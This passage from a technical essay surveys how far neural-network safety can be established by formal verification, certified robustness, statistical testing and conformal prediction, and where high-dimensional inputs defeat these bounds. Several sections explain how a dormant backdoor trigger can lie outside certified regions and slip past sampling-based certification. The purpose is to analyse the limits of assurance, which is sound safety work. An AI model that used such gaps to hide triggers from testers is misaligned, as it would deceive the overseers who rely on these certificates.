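Almost all of the 209 unsettled instances involve images. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner settled every instance for VGG-16 but little more than half for transformers about 2,000 times smaller, though some of the VGG-16 properties allow only one pixel to change. The transformer, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet sets exclude instances that a basic method could prove, so the proportions in the table understate how often verification succeeds on ordinary images.

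Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances. It is unclear whether this is an advance, because the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and they warn that the set may not expose a verifier that gives wrong answers.

The tools sometimes give wrong answers. The organisers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the tool in fourth place, one from the winner, and none from the runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. In 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another because of rounding differences. A certifier who relies on a proof therefore also relies on the software that produced it. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

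The competition covers more than images. Some properties require an output to rise when an input rises, and others require a controller to keep a simulated quadrotor stable. The winner settled all 80 stability instances, for a system with six inputs. These properties are closer to what a safety case needs, partly because the inputs are few and have physical meanings.

### Certified accuracy and its price

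For image classifiers, the property to be proved is usually local robustness, which means that no change to a particular image below a stated size alters the classifier's answer. Developers can train a network to make this easier to prove, but the network then becomes less accurate. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and is proved to be robust on. Each row of the table gives the result for the better of two networks from a 2026 benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe. The permitted change is measured in steps of brightness on a scale from 0 to 255.

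| Images | Permitted change to every pixel | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 steps | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1 step | 41.9% | 28.4% |

Even for these networks, which developers trained to be verifiable, about 5% of 60,000 verification attempts ran out of time after 1,000 seconds.

### Lipschitz bounds

Researchers can avoid the search through cases by limiting how steep the network is. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose a classifier gives each class a score, and L applies to the whole list of scores. Then no change to the image smaller than the following radius can alter the answer, where the size of a change is its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes):

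radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

If the two highest scores are 3 and 1, and L is 1, the radius is about 1.4. The classifier only has to process the image once. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say this guarantee requires the least computation of any currently known.

It is hard to find a small enough L. Multiplying the layers' constants together gives a valid L for the whole network, but usually one much larger than necessary. Ten layers with a constant of 3 each give L = 59,049, which shrinks the radius from 1.4 to 0.00002. The tiny network above always outputs 0, but multiplying its constants gives an L of about 2.8, which confines the output only to [−4, 4], a wider range than interval bound propagation gives.

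Developers therefore design the network so that every layer has a constant of 1. Until recently, this worked only for fairly small models, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters using orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths exactly. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the models' certified accuracy at a radius of 1 was up to 8% higher than that of earlier Lipschitz models.

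This undermines the claim that worst-case guarantees are possible only for toy networks. However, the method has to be part of the design from the start, so it cannot provide guarantees for a model already trained in the ordinary way. Hu and colleagues also had to leave out attention, which language models use to relate words to each other, because its steepness is hard to control. They replaced it with a fixed operation that shifts information between neighbouring parts of the image.

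### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier into a new one that adds random noise to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common result. It requires neither a special design nor access to the weights.

Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every pixel, and a share p of all possible noisy copies get the label "7". If someone alters the image by a distance r, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by r. The two clouds overlap, so the share cannot fall far. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the copies labelled "7" from the rest and the cloud moves straight towards it. The share is then:

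Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The label "7" keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which gives the certified radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If the analyst also has an upper limit q on the runner-up's share, the radius becomes (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

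Nobody knows p exactly, so the analyst estimates a lower limit from a sample of votes. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the analyst can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9993, which caps the radius at 3.2σ. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) shows a ceiling of this kind in its results for handwritten digits, where the certified accuracy of basic smoothing falls abruptly to zero.

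| Certified radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 85.6% | 90.2% |
| 0.75 | 69.0% | 82.6% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 70.6% |
| 1.5 | 0% | 23.8% |
| 1.75 | 0% | 0% |

Better training helps a good deal. SmoothMix, a later method, reaches 96.9% at a radius of 0.75 with σ = 0.25. For large photographs, researchers can use an image generator to remove the noise before passing the image to an existing classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) does this with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on ImageNet.

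Smoothing is the clearest case of a guarantee without an explanation, because the derivation assumes nothing about the classifier. But the guarantee applies to the voting system, not the original model, so a developer has to deploy the vote and run the model thousands of times per answer. Unlike a deterministic proof, the guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence.

### What the certificates cover

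Radii like these are small. A VGG-16 input has 150,528 values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 spread evenly over the image alters every value by 0.0026, which is less than one step of brightness. A dormant trigger can easily lie outside the radius. For example, adding a white square of 3 × 3 pixels to a black background is a change of length 3, twice the largest radius at which any digits in the table above were certified.

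One VNN-COMP benchmark concerns a robot's camera that is allowed only tiny movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. The winner settled 99 of 100 instances, but a robot that drives across a room leaves the certified region almost immediately.

The certificates also show only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a model that is confidently wrong about an image remains confidently wrong throughout the certified region. Certified accuracy excludes such cases only because people have labelled the test images. In use there are no labels, and nothing in the certificate distinguishes a misread image from a correctly read one.

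A larger radius would not solve this. To verify that a car's network recognises pedestrians, an engineer would have to give the verifier the set of all images that show a pedestrian. Nobody can define that set as conditions on pixel values, and such a definition would itself be a pedestrian detector. This specification problem hardly arises for ACAS Xu, because "near and approaching from the left" translates directly into limits on a distance and some angles.

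Even there, one property did not express what the developers wanted. The verifier correctly found that property 2 was false for 35 networks, but the developers concluded that the networks' behaviour was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, so one that has already advised a turn may keep doing so when the other aircraft is far away. Working this out required knowledge of how the system should behave, though not of how each neuron worked.

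Some researchers use a second network to fill the gap. In one benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images. An image generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings, and produces the picture the camera might see. The verifier analyses the generator and the controller as one network with four inputs, so researchers can state a property in terms of position and heading. The winning verifier settled all 60 instances. But any proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and whether real camera images resemble them has to be tested.

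The problem is at least as severe for language, where nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer. The safeNLP benchmark covers two narrower questions, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine and whether a medical query is risky. Its networks have only about 4,000 parameters and take as input 30 numbers that summarise a sentence, which a separate language model helps to compute. For each sentence, the designers generated variants with the same meaning and found the smallest box containing their summaries. The winner proved that the classification stayed the same throughout the box in 418 cases and found a counterexample in the other 662. A counterexample may be a set of 30 numbers that no sentence would produce, and a proof does not cover a paraphrase whose summary falls outside the box.

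## How low a failure rate can testing alone establish?

A tester only has to sample realistic inputs and recognise bad outputs, without formally defining either as a verifier must. Black-box access is enough for this, whatever the model's size. But the number of tests needed grows in proportion to the rarity of the failures the tester wants to rule out.

### Counting failure-free tests

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws n inputs independently from the same distribution. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants this to be at most 5%, so that a model with a failure probability of p or more would probably have been caught. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

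n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For 99% confidence, ln(0.01) is about −4.6, so the tester needs about 4.6/p tests. The 59 runs in Wilks' formula come from the same equation with 95% confidence and p = 0.05.

| Failure probability to establish | Tests at 95% confidence | Tests at 99% confidence | Time for 95%, at an hour per test |
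|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,603 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 340,000 years |

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "confidence" describes how hard the test would have been for a bad system to pass. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95% probability of being good.

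These numbers assume that no test fails. For 95% confidence, a plan that allows one failure needs about 4.7/p tests, and one that allows two needs about 6.3/p. If the developer retrains the model to fix a failure, all the weights may change, so strictly the count starts again from zero.

The tests also have to be independent and correctly judged. Three thousand frames from one video of a warehouse amount to far fewer than three thousand independent encounters. If the judge overlooks half of all failures, the tester needs twice as many tests to establish the same bound, and if the judge always overlooks one kind of failure, no number of tests can bound how often that kind occurs. Bloomfield and Rushby consider these conditions demanding even for a target of 10⁻³.

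### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target in this field is aviation's failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure condition should not be expected during the operational life of all aircraft of one type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 10⁸ to 10⁹ flights of about 90 minutes each, which gives a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per hour. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that even if a fleet of 1,000 aircraft met this target exactly for one critical system, it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

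Littlewood and Strigini asked what an observer should believe after watching a program run for t₀ hours without a failure. They assumed a constant but unknown failure rate. For an observer who starts with no information about that rate, the chance that the program survives another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure, and a 1 in 11 chance of running another 10,000. It would need to run for a billion hours without failure to have an even chance of completing a billion more. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistics cannot solve the problem, because there is too little evidence to analyse.

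Any extrapolation from the rate at which debugging improves a program has to account for diminishing returns. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the program's estimated mean time between failures rose steadily as its developers removed faults. But the total testing time needed to reach each level rose faster, from 22 times the estimated mean after 40 failures to 70 times after 130. The faults that cause the most frequent failures show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less.

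*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* extends such a trend to the failure rates required in aviation for six experimental programs. Even if the trend held perfectly, finding the last bug that must be removed to reach those rates would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Engineers can also run several separately written programs and take a majority vote on their outputs. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions fail independently, two of them fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if the true rate of joint failure is one in ten million hours, a century of testing will most likely reveal no joint failures. Engineers who assumed independence would then claim a rate about 300 times too low. In an experiment by the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson,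 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs, and joint failures were far more common than independence predicts.

The warehouse cart's safety case has the same weakness, because it multiplies the failure probabilities of the network and the laser scanner. About 3,000 tests of each could support a failure probability of one in a thousand for each, but directly checking the product, one in a million, would take about three million encounters with both running.

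Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, their estimate of the testing time needed to establish the aviation target falls to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight-control computers receive many inputs every second. AI developers can use this exception more often because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A small classifier that processes a million images a second would finish three billion tests in 50 minutes.

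The developer may therefore have enough computing time, but still has to find three billion independent, realistic images and check the model's answers. A person who spent ten seconds on each image would need about 950 years without a break.

### Adding confidence from the design

Aircraft software is in use, so engineers must get their confidence in it from something besides tests. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that engineers examine a system's design and construction until they have good reason to think it contains few or no faults. The engineers then combine this prior confidence with a feasible amount of testing, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference.

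Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few engineers could justify one. The conservative version requires only a statement such as "we are 90% confident that the system has no faults". It then uses whichever prior distribution consistent with that statement leads to the weakest conclusion.

Let θ be the prior confidence that the system never fails. For a claim that the failure probability is at most p, the worst case puts all the remaining probability just above p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After n failure-free tests, the confidence in the claim is then:

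θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ)

The next table gives the number of tests needed to reach 95% when p is one in a thousand. The standard formula gave 2,995.

| Prior confidence that there are no faults | Failure-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 747 |
| 50% | 2,943 |
| 10% | 5,140 |
| 1% | 7,536 |

Strong prior confidence cuts the testing by three quarters, but weak prior confidence makes the requirement stricter than the standard one. The two 95% figures mean different things, so this comparison is only practical. Even with the strong prior confidence in the first row, a target of 10⁻⁹ would require about 750 million tests.

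Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for self-driving cars, with a slightly weaker starting belief. Human drivers cause about one death per 92 million miles. To support the claim that a car causes no more deaths per mile than they do, the standard calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million, but one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. No amount of driving would justify claiming that the car is more than a hundred times safer, because the assessor started with no reason to believe it.

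Bloomfield and Rushby reduce the required testing much further by asking instead how long a system is likely to keep running without a failure. They say that, given strong prior confidence, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. Suppose an engineer is 95% confident that a system has no faults, and assumes the least favourable failure rate if it has some. After n failure-free hours, the chance of another 10n is at least 96%. An observer with no prior information would put it at 1 in 11. But the engineer could already guarantee a 95% chance before running any tests, so almost all the assurance comes from the design.

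This allows a staged release, which Bloomfield and Rushby call bootstrapping. The first year's small fleet might need 100,000 safe hours, which 10,000 hours of testing can support. That year's operation then provides evidence for the second year, when the fleet is larger. Bloomfield and Rushby accept the safety researcher Philip Koopman's point that this is sound only if the initial confidence is justified. Later work described in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) turns the idea into a formal policy for self-driving cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a conservative prediction from the one before.

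A high θ is hard to justify for an opaque model because nobody understands the design well enough. A proof like those for ACAS Xu could provide some prior confidence without an explanation, but only about the property proved. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing this confidence partly on simpler safety subsystems around the network, which means most of the argument is about those subsystems rather than the network.

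A developer might instead point to a good record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, after n successes in n attempts and no other information, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes would give 92%. However, a success here means that a product achieved the required failure rate, and for very low rates the developer cannot know whether any of the ten did. The calculation also assumes that the new model resembles the old ones in every way that matters. For a large language model, whose users regularly find failures, a realistic value of θ is close to zero.

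Software updates weaken the argument further. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles and the developer then changes its software. Zhao and colleagues calculate that if the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, the new version must drive about 19 million more miles without a fatality. If the assessor is 80% confident, it must drive about 170 million, more than twice what the original needed.

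### RoMA and gRoMA

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose to certify opaque models by testing, without any prior confidence in the design. Under their scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances that the model must tolerate, such as glare or scratches on a lens. The developer must then use the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA to show that the model meets the limit.

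The first stage would be an improvement whatever tools the developer used. Levy and Perl compare it with setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They point out that the main regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, require developers to control risk but don't specify how much is acceptable.

The second stage has to deal with failures too rare to count. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, solve this by measuring how close the model comes to failing and fitting a curve to the results:

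1. Take an input that the model classifies correctly and make many randomly disturbed copies.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence that the model gives to any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, apply the Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a fitted power and rescales them, and test again.
4. If the scores now look normal, use the fitted curve to calculate the chance that a wrong answer's confidence exceeds a chosen threshold. If they don't, report that the method has failed.

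In one example with 10,000 copies of a photograph, the scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated chance of failure was about 4%. The transformation matters because, without it, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test photographs produced normally distributed scores.

gRoMA extends this from one input to a whole category, such as images of pedestrians. It applies RoMA to a random sample of correctly classified inputs, averages the results, and adds an error margin from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

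The experiment that Levy and Perl cite does not support their claim that RoMA is accurate to within 1% on ACAS Xu networks. The experiment, reported in *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025), was meant to compare RoMA's results with exact counts, but those counts finished on only six small synthetic networks. All five counts for ACAS Xu stopped at the 24-hour limit, so there was nothing to compare RoMA's results with.

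On the six synthetic networks, RoMA's estimates were indeed within about one percentage point of the true failure rates, but those rates were high, between 11% and 95%. For the network that failed least often, RoMA estimated 9.6% and the true rate was 10.6%. The estimate was too low, which is the unsafe direction. An error of one percentage point is reasonable for a common event, but it is ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹.

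The same team tried the method on two versions of BERT trained to classify film reviews. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores appeared normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimates were still close to the results of trying every possible single-letter error. A sample gave robustness scores of 94.44% and 93.94%, compared with 94.61% and 93.84% from the exhaustive test. But again, the failures were common enough to appear many times in a modest sample.

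When the normality test fails, Levy and Perl suggest either narrowing the range of disturbances until the scores look normal, which leaves the rest uncertified, or testing every case, which is rarely possible. The certificate covers only random disturbances, not attackers or inputs outside the agreed range.

### Can a fitted curve reach 10⁻⁹?

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with an emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operational hour. They report no measurements and describe the case as a proof of concept.

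Hoeffding's inequality alone makes that limit unreachable. For an average of n independent values between 0 and 1, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−2nt²). To get a margin of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence, the developer needs:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a million images a second, this would take about 73,000 years, even if each image needed only one run instead of a full set of disturbed copies. The number of images is about 500 million times the 4.6 billion tests in the first table. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many images because it uses only the range of the values, so it has to hold even for values that vary as much as a coin toss. A simple count of failure-free tests requires far fewer because it uses the fact that failures are rare.

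The size of the limit also depends on whether failures are counted per hour or per picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if any misread picture counts as a failure, a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour means roughly 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per picture.

Fitting a curve avoids the need for large samples only by extrapolating. On a normal curve, an event with probability 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 1,000 scores typically lies a little more than three above it, so the developer has no data for the part of the curve that determines the answer.

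Suppose a model's scores on randomly disturbed copies of an image follow a perfect normal curve, except that one disturbance in a million activates a dormant trigger and makes the model give a wrong answer with full confidence. A sample of 10,000 copies would miss the trigger 99 times out of 100. The sampled scores would then pass the normality test, and the curve might give a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ when the true value is 10⁻⁶. Passing the test means only that it found no significant departure from a normal curve in the sample. It does not guarantee that the results are sound, although Levy and Katz say it does. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead to the certification of an unsafe system.

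Even without a trigger, small estimation errors become large ones in the tail. With 200 samples, a 5% error in the standard deviation is common. If the developer underestimates it by that much, an estimated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ is really about 6 × 10⁻⁹.

### Conformal prediction

Levy and Perl suggest conformal prediction as one way to certify language models in future work. The method doesn't assume a normal distribution or require any knowledge of the model. It attaches a range to each answer and guarantees how often the range contains the correct answer, but it doesn't limit how often the model is wrong.

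For the cart, an engineer could collect 19 encounters not used in training, measure the true distances, and sort the network's 19 errors by size. Suppose the 18th smallest is 30 centimetres. The cart then reports every new estimate as a range of 30 centimetres either way, so an estimate of 5 metres becomes "between 4.7 and 5.3 metres".

This range contains the true distance at least 90% of the time. If the new encounter comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it falls within the first 18 with probability 18/20. In general, for a permitted miss rate α and n calibration examples, the engineer uses the error ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number. The proof does not depend on how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

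Conformal prediction sets its range by ranking examples, so a smaller miss rate requires more of them. A miss rate of 10⁻³ requires at least 999 examples, and 10⁻⁹ requires at least 999,999,999. With fewer, the method can guarantee that rate only by giving an infinite range, which rules nothing out. Conformal prediction therefore faces much the same limit as counting failure-free tests.

The 90% is also marginal, meaning it is an average over all encounters and all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. With only 19 examples, about one calibration set in twelve gives a range that is right less than 80% of the time.

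The guarantee is an average over encounters, so it can hold even if the range is always wrong for some group of people. Suppose a tenth of the people in the warehouse wear dark clothes. A range that is always right for people in light clothes and always wrong for people in dark ones is right 90% of the time, which satisfies the guarantee. The engineer can fix this by calibrating separately for each group, but only for groups that somebody has thought of and that have enough examples. Inputs containing a dormant trigger are a group that nobody has identified. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of a miss, since an error of 31 centimetres and an error of 5 metres each count as one miss.

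Distribution shift removes the guarantee, because the new encounter is no longer equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. If the company issues dark uniforms and half the people in the warehouse wear them, the same range is right only 50% of the time. An engineer who knew about the uniforms could give the dark-clothed examples more weight and recalibrate. If nobody told the engineer, the cart would keep reporting ranges of 30 centimetres either way as 90% reliable.

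## Where do high-dimensional inputs defeat the bounds?

Several of the methods described so far work well with five input variables but fail with 784, for three reasons. Nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Most inputs can lie close to a failure even if failures are extremely rare. The bound that a computer can prove may be much wider than the true one.

### Too many inputs to cover

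Testing every combination of ten values for each of five inputs takes 10⁵ runs, or under two minutes at a thousand runs a second. Doing the same with ten values for each pixel of a 784-pixel image takes 10⁷⁸⁴ runs. A language model that reads tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

A cleverer choice of test points doesn't help much. Mathematicians call this the curse of dimensionality, meaning that the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Take d inputs between 0 and 1, and a model whose output never changes by more than the largest change in any input. Novak (2014), in *Some Results on the Complexity of Numerical Integration*, gives a theorem from 1971 on estimating the average output of such a model. With n runs on an evenly spaced grid, the worst-case error is exactly:

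d/(2d + 2) × n^(−1/d)

No other fixed rule for choosing n points does better. Reaching an error of 0.1 takes 3,125 runs with five inputs and about 10⁵⁴⁸ runs with 784 inputs.

Smoother functions need fewer runs, but still too many. If a function of d inputs has k bounded derivatives, the error after n runs shrinks in proportion to n^(−k/d), as Nikolai Bakhvalov proved in 1959. With 784 inputs and k = 2, halving the error still multiplies the number of runs by about 10¹¹⁸. Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2012), in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions*, proved that for any fixed k the number of runs needed still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

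Bakhvalov's proof uses a function made of 2n small bumps that do not overlap. The n runs can test at most n of them, so at least n remain untested. If those untested bumps, which are much like dormant triggers, point down instead of up, the function's average changes but every test result stays the same.

Worst-case bounds need the function's maximum. *Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* (2019) explains that, for many classes of functions, finding the maximum is practically as hard as approximating the function everywhere. An adaptive search can use earlier results to rule out some areas, but Serré, Beja-Battais and colleagues (2024) proved in *LIPO+* that one family of such methods quickly becomes purely random search as the number of inputs grows.

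*Every Call is Precious* (Fourati, Kharrat and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar lower bound for maximisation but considers its practical relevance limited, because the functions used to prove it are nearly constant apart from a spike. That is reasonable for tuning an engine but less reassuring in a safety case, because a network with a dormant trigger could have the same shape.

These theorems apply only to methods that observe outputs at chosen points, and not to verifiers, which also read the weights.

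### Why averages escape

Random sampling avoids the curse of dimensionality when the goal is to estimate an average. If a model's output lies between −1 and 1, the mean of n random runs has a typical error of at most 1/√n for any number of inputs d, because the variance of that mean is the output's variance, which is at most 1, divided by n. The bump argument no longer works because nobody can place the bumps to avoid test points that have not yet been drawn. However, the bound applies to the typical error and does not guarantee that the error of a particular sample will be that small.

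A failure probability is also an average. Ehre and colleagues write it as an integral over all inputs of a function that is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, weighted by how likely each input is. If 1% of inputs cause a failure, 10,000 random runs give an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, whether each input consists of five numbers or 150,528.

More sophisticated random methods improve little on plain sampling when there are many inputs. Novak's *Optimal Algorithms for Numerical Integration* (2023) gives their best possible error as proportional to n^(−k/d − 1/2). With d = 784 inputs and k = 1, the exponent is −0.501, compared with −0.5 for plain sampling.

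Random sampling can estimate an average accurately even when inputs have many dimensions, but it can miss the maximum. Suppose a model fails only if each of 784 pixels lies within its own range, one tenth as wide as the full scale. If pixel values are independent and uniformly distributed, the failure probability is 10⁻⁷⁸⁴. Sampling would correctly put this probability close to zero, but couldn't show whether the failure region exists.

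### When most inputs lie close to a failure

When inputs have many dimensions, a small change in the right direction can turn almost any input into one that causes a failure, so an attacker does not have to find a failure by chance.

Suppose a model is given 784-pixel images of pure noise, with each pixel's brightness independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and it fails whenever the mean brightness is below 0.5. The mean brightness has a standard deviation of about 0.01. An attacker who moves an image a Euclidean distance of 1 by darkening every pixel equally lowers its mean by about 0.036, or 3.5 standard deviations. All but about 3 in 10,000 images are therefore within a distance of 1 of a failure. The result is the same for any number of pixels d, because the standard deviation and the shift are both proportional to 1/√d.

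Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give an inequality that covers failure regions of any shape and size. If the region fills a share v of the cube of possible images, the share of the cube within a distance ε of it is at least:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(v) + √(2π) × ε)

The next table gives distances, calculated with this formula, that are large enough to reach the region from 99% of noise images. The last two columns show the change when it is spread evenly over the image, in brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

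| Share of noise images that fail | Sufficient distance | Change per pixel, 784 pixels | Change per value, 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.9 | 8 steps | 0.6 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2 | 20 steps | 1.4 steps |
| 1 in a million | 2.8 | 26 steps | 1.9 steps |
| 1 in a billion | 3.3 | 30 steps | 2.2 steps |

A failure that random testing would find once in a billion attempts can be about two brightness steps away from almost every large noise image, because the region of failing inputs can be extremely thin in some directions and still extend across the whole cube of possible images.

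Shafahi and colleagues use the inequality to prove that adversarial examples are inevitable under certain assumptions:

- Every pixel lies between 0 and 1.
- The classifier gives a label to every point in the cube.
- The label in question covers at most half of the cube.
- The images of that class have a probability density of at most U, where evenly distributed noise has a density of 1.

Take a random image from the class. With at least the following probability, either the classifier already gets it wrong or an image with a different label lies within a distance ε:

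1 − U × exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version is from *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects the exponent in the original statement.

In the proof, the other labels cover at least half of the cube, so almost all of the cube is within ε of them. The safe images must fit into the small remaining volume, so their probability is at most that volume multiplied by U. For U = 1 and ε = 1, at least 99.3% of the class is unsafe.

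### Do real images meet the assumptions?

The theorem depends heavily on U, which can be enormous if real photographs, which are nothing like noise, occupy only a tiny part of the cube. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, point out that people recognise images robustly, so a robust classifier must be possible for at least some natural tasks. They prove that such a classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Concentration alone is not enough, because two classes could share the same small volume. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier exists, though the proof doesn't give a general way to find it.

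Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested for concentration by fitting a box around each class in three collections of images. For photographs of vegetable seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the average box filled about 10⁻³⁵⁰⁰⁰ of the cube. This figure is rough because they had to add tens of thousands of altered copies of the photographs to have enough data. With a U of that size, the theorem is vacuous for these images, because it covers only changes longer than about 160 and the cube's longest diagonal is 166.

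The images were still easy to attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on the three collections at four resolutions, with several defences. They measured the mean squared change per pixel needed to make a network misclassify 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the change needed fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated images, even for the most robust network at each resolution. Forcing a particular wrong label took only a modestly larger change.

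It is unclear whether the number of pixels is the real cause. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged images of handwritten digits by turning each pixel into a block of identical pixels, and proved that this doesn't change the best achievable robustness relative to the size of the image. But ordinary training produced less robust classifiers for the larger digits. Networks for CIFAR-10 photographs were far easier to fool than networks for enlarged digits with about the same number of inputs, so Shafahi and colleagues blame the complexity of the images more than their dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much is due to the geometry of the data and how much to the design of the networks.

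The objection about real data does not apply to one geometric argument, because it concerns noise that the engineer adds. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) relates the error rate in normally distributed noise to the distance to the nearest error. Suppose an engineer adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every pixel of a real 784-pixel image, and the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. At least half of the copies then lie within 0.23 of an error, although the noise moved them about 2.8 from the original image. If the error rate is one in a million, at least half still lie within 0.48 of an error. For half of the copies to be at least 2.8 away from any error, the error rate would have to be below about 10⁻¹⁷², which no test could establish.

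### Low mean dimension is no protection

The handwritten-digit classifier that Hoyt and Owen studied had a mean dimension of 2 or less before softmax, so its raw scores depended mostly on pixels acting alone or in pairs. This does not rule out fooling it with a coordinated change to hundreds of pixels, because such an attack does not require any interaction between pixels.

Suppose a score adds half of the 784 pixels and subtracts the other half. Its mean dimension is exactly 1. If the pixels are independent and uniformly distributed, the score has a standard deviation of about 8.1. Moving each pixel up or down at random by 8 brightness steps typically changes the score by 0.9. An attacker who chooses the direction for each pixel can change it by 24.6, or three standard deviations, because the small effects then all add up, even though each pixel accounts for only 1/784 of the variance. With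 d input values, the attacker changes the score about √d times as much as random noise typically does, which is 28 times here and 388 times for an image with 150,528 values.

Shafahi and colleagues attacked networks trained on the same collection of digits. Their most robust networks resisted most attacks until the permitted change passed a threshold, then abruptly failed against most of them. Hoyt and Owen also calculated their mean dimensions from images with independent pixels, so these averages are weak evidence about the neighbourhood of a real digit. They acknowledge that the relevant images are probably a small set.

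### Proved limits that are too wide

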